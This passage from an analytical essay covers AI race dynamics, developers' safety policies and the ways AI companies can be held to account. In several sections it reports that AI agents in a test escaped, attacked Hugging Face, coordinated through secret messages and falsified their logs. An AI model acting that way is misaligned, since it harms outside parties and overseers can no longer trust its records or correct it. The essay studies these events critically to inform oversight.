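| Enmity 0.5, nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, everybody knows every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, having more teams or more information makes disaster more likely, and less enmity between teams makes it less likely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) therefore applies the model to a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits, which would make winning matter less.

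Adding teams can sometimes reduce the risk. Armstrong and colleagues also consider the case where each team knows only its own capability, so weak teams take risks and strong ones don't need to. If µ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from about 2 percent with two teams to about 0.5 percent with five, because a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

The model has one finish line and one decision. Precautions never help a team win, though in reality a business might pay more for a reliable AI model, as Hanson expects. Only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas a real developer in third place can also do plenty of harm. This omission matters because the team in third place may be the most tempted to skip precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development,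 and turned to the unsafe option when they fell behind.

### Rivals who can slow down

In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, developers choose how fast to go. Each of N labs decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, and V measures how much one more month of delay reduces the accumulated danger. If a common rule binds all the labs, it is worth slowing down until V falls to r, the monthly discount rate. A lab that is racing stops slowing down much sooner, when

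$$V = Nr + \kappa (N-1)\pi$$

where κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The first term is Nr instead of r because each lab bears only 1/N of the danger that its own speed adds. The second term is what it can win from the others by arriving early.

With three labs and Gan's numbers, the racing threshold is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the threshold under a common rule. Racing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. The chance is 53 percent when two labs race and 81 percent when four or five do.

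Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would race at that speed, so these numbers are not forecasts. The comparison between racing and a common rule is more informative, but it depends on safety research making steady progress. If researchers learned nothing during a delay, slowing down would only prolong the danger.

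Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Even if every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the labs would put the rest into going faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent.

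*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and respond, which Armstrong's teams and Gan's labs cannot do. Each firm keeps developing until it chooses to stop for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Past a certain point, each would rather stop, provided the other stops too. If each can immediately see what the other does, the race ends by that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow. Both may keep racing until disaster is certain if they learn of each other's actions too slowly, or if each thinks it too likely that the other is reckless and will never stop.

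This is compatible with the earlier finding that information adds danger, because the information is of a different kind. Learning that a rival is close behind gives the leader a reason to hurry, while learning that the rival has stopped makes it safe to stop. But even the second kind can backfire for a while at middling levels of trust, when somewhat faster monitoring tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first.

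The same economists let firms slow down and speed up again in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Suppose two equally advanced firms would each increase their profits by 20 percent a year if both raced, but safety research can keep up with only half that speed. Slowing to match it lowers each firm's profit growth by 10 percentage points. If racing carries a risk of disaster above 10 percent a year, both are better off going slowly. Each might still be tempted to pull ahead alone, but when the danger is high enough, mutual restraint, unlike mutual racing, sustains itself.

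Fudenberg and Koh find that profit-seeking rivals can restrain each other without a regulator, but they assume that both firms know how great the danger is. In practice, developers disagree about it. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models for a time, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. OpenAI's unreleased research model shows that this is a practical problem.

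### What the developers have done

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. More recent promises that depend on what rivals do mostly allow a developer to do less about safety.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy set out capability levels and the protections each required, and committed the company to pause development if it could not put those protections in place. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its standards if a rival reached a dangerous level without comparable protections. In February 2026 the company dropped the commitment to pause. In the new policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone,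 "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

*Time* reported that Anthropic now promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a separate appendix for its commitments about competitors, as does *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. A promise to be careful when ahead is roughly what Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict, since in that model a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

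OpenAI added a similar term to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. On paper, it allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards almost to a careless rival's level, but no further. If every developer followed such a rule, none could start a race to the bottom, but a single developer without the rule could. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

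The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some precautions for the whole industry. It says that whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

Whether Anthropic was right that pausing alone achieves little may depend on how many teams are competing. Armstrong and colleagues don't calculate what a single careful team can achieve, but their assumptions imply an answer. If there are two teams, µ and e both equal 1, and one team makes a credible public promise of complete safety, the other needs fewer shortcuts to win. Its best response is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to 12. The careful team also does better than before, because it wins a third of the time and never causes a disaster. With five teams, however, the careful team has almost no chance of winning,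 the other four race much as before, and the risk falls only from 80 percent to 75.

Anthropic's argument has some force because it has several serious competitors. Gan likewise finds that when one lab holds back, the others slow down only partly. But one careful developer's restraint does not make the world more dangerous in either model, although Anthropic's policy suggests it could. That would happen only if the developer's safety research and influence reduced risk by more than the extra pressure it puts on rivals increased it, and both models leave out the research and influence.

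Rivals have also copied one another's precautions. The blogger TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is unhappy that Anthropic has moved away from firm commitments, but credits its original policy with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write similar frameworks, an idea that California and New York later put into law. However, copying a rival's framework is easier than matching a pause in development, and all three companies made sure their frameworks were flexible.

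The Hugging Face attack tested these intentions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused its own model training. Anthropic also paused some training while it investigated incidents of its own. Yet Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reports that on 28 August, about five weeks after disclosing the attack, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Hanson expected a misbehaving system to harm mainly its maker and customers, but the victim here was another company.

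### A resignation and a letter

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as careful. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

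Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before any would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps. His account is therefore good evidence of how people inside the company justify going fast, but weak evidence that they have already cut corners.

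He also mentioned what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. In the race model, this would count as enmity, which raises the risk even if the fear is unfounded. Several developers can each believe they are the most responsible, but at most one can be right.

Six weeks earlier, on 28 July, employees of the leading developers, including many of Coxon's colleagues, published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. TheZvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories by the next day and quotes an estimate that they included about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent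 of Google DeepMind's. Amodei signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

Critics attacked it from both sides. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could well kill everyone, said it played down the danger. Others warned that government controls on the pace of AI would mainly protect the leading companies' profits. That suspicion is reasonable, because competitors who agree to produce less normally do so at their customers' expense, and one OpenAI signatory acknowledged that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems. But monopolists seldom ask for public arrangements that bind them, and the signatories asked for one that would bind their own employers.

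OpenAI supported both July letters, although one praises competition and the other describes it as the obstacle. Gan's model could partly reconcile them. In the model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of a common rule. The open-weights letter asks for much less, since a company can release a model months after building it and keep its methods secret. Anything the company does publish also reaches foreign rivals.

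### One project or several

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. If every team did, a single project would remain, perhaps under a government. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI, although it wanted to win the race with China rather than end it.

A single American project would have no domestic competitors, so it could stop for six months to examine a worrying model without losing customers, and it would have only one set of secrets to guard. But it would remove most of the protections that competition provides. Customers and employees would have nowhere else to go, whereas Coxon could leave OpenAI for another developer and compare the two. Journalists and courts would lose the help of rivals who know where to look for evidence, as Ida Tarbell's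 source at Pure Oil did.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively argued against a single project, largely because it would concentrate so much power. They also doubted that it would end the race to develop AGI. A merger would remove competition among Western companies, but China might see a state project as a greater threat and speed up.

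In the race model, greater hostility can cancel nearly all the benefit of having fewer teams. If five companies with enmity of 0.5 know one another's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67.2 percent. Merging them into two national projects that regard each other's success as a catastrophe, with enmity of 1, lowers the chance only to 66.7 percent. The enmity figures are invented, but officials may well care more than companies about who wins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

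Gan's common rule can stop a race without a merger. It leaves three separate labs in business, so customers and employees would keep their alternatives. But it has to bind all three labs, and whoever enforces it gains power over the whole industry.

### If everyone has the technology

Spreading AI as widely as possible avoids that concentration of power but puts dangerous abilities into more hands. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew this in advance. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made them by baking sand in a microwave.

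He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, some discovery will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts or solve problems that need worldwide cooperation, and among billions of people, some would always cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

The more people hold a dangerous tool, the more likely it is that one of them will use it to cause a catastrophe. If one in a million holders would do so in any given year, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1 percent a year with ten thousand holders and 63 percent with a million.

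The remedies Bostrom considers are effective world government and preventive policing so thorough that it might require constantly watching everyone. He acknowledges that these would themselves be dangerous, and together they are close to what Bryan Caplan fears most.

Vitalik Buterin proposes improving defences so that many people can hold powerful tools without any of them being able to destroy much. If defences stopped 99 of every 100 attempts in the example above, a million people could have the tool and the yearly risk would still be about 1 percent. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he recommends technologies such as better air filtering, early detection of epidemics, and software that its makers can prove free of certain flaws. None of these requires a ruler to decide whom to trust, and most are hard to use in an attack.

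Whether this works depends on how quickly people can put the defences in place. The open-weights letter argues similarly that people defending software need models as good as the attackers'. The Firefox attacks partly support this argument, because the developers had already written the fixes and the danger came from the delay before users received them. Faster updates would remove much of that danger. Closed models are currently only a few months ahead of open ones, which gives defenders some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. A hospital can update its software in that time but can hardly replace its ventilation, so biological threats are harder to prepare for.

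## Who can hold AI companies, and governments that use AI, to account?

By December 2026 the European Commission, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), members of Congress and several states' attorneys general had demanded information from OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face, but none had yet imposed a penalty. OpenAI says it is tightening its controls on agents and isolating its tests better. But California's attorney general complains that the company has not answered his detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot verify much of what OpenAI says about these changes.

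Kun uses Magna Carta to explain what an overseer needs. In 1215 the English barons made King John agree that they could elect twenty-five of their number to hold him to the charter. Any four of the twenty-five could tell him he had broken it and demand redress, and if he refused, the barons could use force. About ten weeks later the Pope annulled the charter at John's request, and the barons went to war. Those who oversee AI companies have no army to use against them, so it matters what each overseer can find out, what it may judge, and what it can do to a company that ignores it.

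### Regulators in Brussels and Washington

The European Commission probably has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information from the developers of the most advanced models, test the models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or recalled (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its annual worldwide sales, whichever is higher. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that orders to correct problems will outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

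So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses precautions with the developer. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information. One set covered security, outside testing and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and another went to more than thirty companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies. The dialogues may have improved some precautions, but the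 new powers have not yet led to any publicly known change in conduct.

The proceedings could also fail. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover models that are still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during a test, but said they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission can act against a careless test only after it has gone wrong.

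It also has to expect opposition from the US government. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and said it would pay "a very big price" (Joana Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

The Commission is also trying to protect competition. In December 2025 it opened an antitrust investigation of Meta, which had stopped other companies from offering general-purpose AI assistants through WhatsApp's tool for businesses while keeping its own assistant in the app. Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight* notes that the Commission was considering an emergency order against the policy, a measure it had used only once before.

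In the United States, the FTC relies on its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. It disclosed its investigation on 30 September, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents two weeks later, and demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand for documents ran to 50 pages. The agency can learn a great deal this way, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence under this law. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek a fine if the company breaks it. By early November the FTC had announced no legal action, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

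The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, disagrees with OpenAI about whether its models were following instructions when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has described the attack as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Ferguson said in September that logs showed AI systems following the instructions they had received, and that companies must answer for the harm they do. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI told its models to hack but did not tell them to leave the test. If a court puts more weight on the instruction to hack, OpenAI will find it harder to present the attack as an unforeseeable accident.

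### State laws

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, so most AI legislation has come from the states. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks and report some serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing certain whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, and Illinois has also passed a law of this kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

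| | In force from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (advanced models) | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

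SB 53 did not work in its first important case. Developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law exempts safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law, Mission Local reports.

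In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is not neutral, and an annual audit might easily have missed the software flaw that the agents exploited. Newsom had objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models would give people a false sense of security, but in this case the most advanced models of a leading developer did the damage.

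SB 53 mainly holds companies to their own promises. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented it as a way to turn developers' voluntary commitments into law and put all developers on the same footing. A developer must follow the framework it publishes, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. The fines are also small relative to the size of these companies. If a developer's framework required a week's delay to a release that would cost it $20 million, a $1 million fine would not stop it from breaking the rule, even if it was certain to be caught.

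California sued OpenAI on 16 November under an older and much broader law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He filed the case quickly, within four months of OpenAI's disclosure of the attack, but if it lasts as long as the federal search case against Google, California will not get its remedy until 2031.

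### The White House accord

The White House has so far relied on voluntary terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know what the auditors should check. The accord is not legally binding, but the government is an important customer and can put pressure on a company that breaks it.

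An audit's findings depend on its terms. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could leave one another secret messages, that 700 joined the attack, and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days in June and July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Their report still embarrassed OpenAI, so it was more than a public relations exercise, but it could not establish what managers had known and when.

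Kun describes a more independent arrangement. In 2020, researchers audited pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with software, to see whether the software treated different groups fairly. The researchers set their own questions, including whether someone could tamper with the training data, and pymetrics helped them examine its code. Both sides agreed that the researchers would publish any bad findings after giving the company thirty days to fix the problem. Kun warns that without real consequences an audit can become "audit-washing", which gives a powerful company the appearance of accountability.

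### What lawsuits did to Character.AI

The clearest case of a lawsuit changing an AI company's conduct is the one against Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters. In February 2024 a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of such conversations. His mother sued the company that October, and other families later sued too. In May 2025 a federal judge let her case go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Two months later it agreed to settle with several families.

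Character.AI changed its product about thirteen months after the first lawsuit and twenty-one months after the boy's death. The families weren't solely responsible for the change, because legislators and the FTC were also pressing the company by then. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general warned Character.AI and other chatbot makers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

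Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Investors had once valued it at over $1 billion, and in December a buyer bid a little over $32 million for its platform at auction. Its two founders had moved to Google in August 2024 under a deal that reportedly cost Google $2.7 billion, so they had made most of their money from the company before anyone sued it. Bankruptcy also leaves little for people who were harmed and haven't yet settled.

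The sale also put users at a new risk, because a buyer might want their private conversations. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reported the states' objection. Character.AI says the buyer will not receive the accounts and data of users under eighteen, but will receive other users' data.

OpenAI faces similar claims but has far more money to defend itself. Eight states sued it on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and misled adults about its safety. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the states want fines and court orders against misleading claims, and that some want OpenAI to delete data it collected from minors. OpenAI replied that it had already introduced parental controls and protections for younger users. A settlement that would ruin a company like Character.AI might be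 a minor expense for OpenAI, so the court orders may matter more than the fines.

### Owners and boards

A board can learn more about a company than any regulator can, and it can dismiss the chief executive without proving anything in court. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, then the board of a non-profit that controlled the business, fired Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days he was back. According to ABC News' *FTC launches inquiry into artificial intelligence deals such as Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft, the company's main investor, supported the staff, and most of the directors then resigned. The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but the company depended more on its employees and Microsoft than on the board.

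OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit company in 2025. A non-profit foundation still appoints the directors, and a binding agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee can stop a release, but that power was little help against the Hugging Face attack in July, because the attack began in an internal test and did not depend on a model's release.

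Anthropic has a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public in November 2026, and the trust is meant to stop new shareholders from forcing the company to put profit before safety. But Anthropic said when it first described the trust in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, so the protection depends on who holds the votes. The trustees have never publicly overruled the company's managers, so outsiders don't know how they would act in a serious conflict.

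The public offering gave Anthropic a new duty to tell investors about its main risks. The company warned them that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force it to redesign its models. Shareholders can sue if a company misleads them about these risks. But the law protects them as investors, so they would have little basis to sue over a reckless decision that made money.

### Employees

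Most of these overseers need somebody inside the company to tell them where to look. SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue an employer who retaliates and recover their legal costs (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). But late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law's special protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A contractor or an engineer from another team who saw a falsified log would have to rely on weaker general laws.

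The EU's AI Office has set up a secure inbox where insiders, including contractors, can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Anonymity protects insiders best when many of them know the same information. If only three engineers knew about an incident, their employer could probably guess which one reported it.

A company can also give people a financial reason to stay silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped these terms within days of a report by the news site Vox. The case fits Besley and Prat's model of bribed newspapers quite well, because the company needed every former employee to keep quiet. A few who preferred to talk and one journalist were enough to make the arrangement public.

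### Voters

CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that 64 percent of American adults in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC said AI was developing too fast. Eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes restrict where and how companies can build, but a company that can't build in one county can try another. Opponents objected mainly to electricity bills, water use and pollution, and local ballots can't settle how a developer tests its models or what a government does with them.

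Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI probably decided few races outside some local ones, but that strong federal legislation had become much more likely. A new law would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. But committees can issue subpoenas without his approval. Members of Congress who asked OpenAI for records of the Hugging Face attack got little, but some of them will chair committees and be able to compel an answer.

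### When a government is the user

People often find it even harder to challenge a government's use of AI. The Houston school district decided teachers' dismissals and bonuses using ratings from a private company's algorithm, which was meant to calculate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results. Kun notes that neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software had arrived at a rating. The teachers won in court and the district gave up the algorithm, but this took about ten years. The teachers also had a union to bring the case, while someone refused a welfare payment or a visa usually has no union to do so.

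Military and intelligence uses are harder to oversee because they are mostly secret. The EU's AI Act bans some government practices, such as scoring citizens in ways that threaten their rights, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, an AI supplier made the first serious attempt to limit such uses.

Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Pentagon and sought assurances that the government would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its officials said they did not intend to use it for either purpose Anthropic feared, and that a contractor should not decide how the armed forces operate. The second point has some merit, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's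 chief executive. But the Pentagon's position relies heavily on what counts as lawful, and the NSA collected Americans' telephone records for years under a legal interpretation that a court kept secret.

The talks broke down in late February 2026. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The designation is meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems.

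The government had acted under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation, and in August the court ruled that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

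The majority's reasoning would make it hard for any supplier to act as a check. A company can enforce limits on a customer only if it keeps some control over the product, and the appeals court accepted that control as a reason to exclude the company.

At least two competitors, OpenAI and xAI, accepted the term that Anthropic had refused, which allowed the Pentagon to use their models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced its agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks hours after the talks with Anthropic collapsed. It said its contract kept limits similar to Anthropic's by ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Critics thought the wording did little more than restate existing law, and within days OpenAI added a more explicit clause about surveillance.

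Some consumers rewarded Anthropic for refusing, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Sales to the public may make it easier for a developer to turn down a government contract. But they don't restrain the government, which had other suppliers. Nobody without a security clearance can tell whether the dispute changed the government's use of AI.

### Lobbying, secrecy and lack of expertise

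People who doubt that overseers can control the AI industry often point to the industry's influence over those overseers. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies. Ferguson, who is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic at the FTC, also helps run the White House's AI task force. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation.

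To escape accountability, a company would have to win over many overseers at once. The states that have sued OpenAI include Republican-led Idaho and Arkansas as well as Democratic California, and the European Commission does not depend on American campaign donations. A government trying to buy four newspapers faces a similar problem, because a report in any one of them is enough to expose it. Companies also lobby for different things. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

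This protection would disappear if Congress replaced the states' laws with a weak federal law, because the industry would then have only one American legislature to persuade. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025, California Attorney General Bonta announced that he had joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing one such attempt (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic said the wording was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

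Secrecy also makes it harder to hold AI companies to account. At the end of 2025, xAI sued California over a law that makes developers disclose what data they train on, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Companies do have legitimate secrets, and a full public account of how a model broke into a computer network would help the next attacker. Kun accepts that disclosure can conflict with safety, privacy and intellectual property.

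Regulation usually requires companies to report to a regulator in confidence, as the EU and SB 53 do. The public then has to trust the regulator, much as it had to trust the secret court that approved the NSA's programmes. Victims can also reveal attacks, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI disclosed the one it had suffered, so a company could hide an attack only if the victim didn't notice or kept quiet. But OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own logs, so even an honest developer may be unable to give an overseer an accurate account.

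Overseers may also fail to understand what they are told. The unit that enforces the EU's rules on advanced models had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). By the end of August, it had sent questions to nearly that many companies about training data alone. The Commission has recruited a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). But independent experts are hard to find. Marciniak's *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that university researchers often lack the computing power to check developers' claims about their best models, and may depend on those same developers to provide it.

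The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and his co-author Greg Beato would let developers release products without permission and leave customers to judge them. Kun replies that this is like King John telling the barons to leave England if they think he plunders too much. Their proposal also leaves out people who are not customers, such as Houston's teachers. Kun prefers the model of the networking industry, which pays for a neutral laboratory at the University of New Hampshire to test its members' equipment. A similar laboratory for AI could build expertise by working with many developers, and no single developer would be paying for its own verdict. Networking companies need the tests to sell their products. AI developers have no comparable commercial reason to let outsiders look for dangers that customers can't see, so a government would probably have to require such testing.

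## Could advanced AI remove the conditions that both checks need?

Rulers and companies have always needed other people to get things done, and those people could sometimes refuse. The most serious argument against relying on accountability and competition is that advanced AI could end this need. AI could also weaken the other four conditions for a check. Overseers might see less, have less to threaten with and run out of time to act, and rivals might fall too far behind to offer an alternative.

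### People who could refuse

In March 1920, rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and declared a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled, and around twelve million workers went on strike. Civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, and officials at the central bank would not pay him without an authorised signature. He gave up after four days, because he could not run a country with soldiers alone. But the power to refuse had also helped him, because the army's commanders would not fire on the rebels when the government asked the army to stop them.

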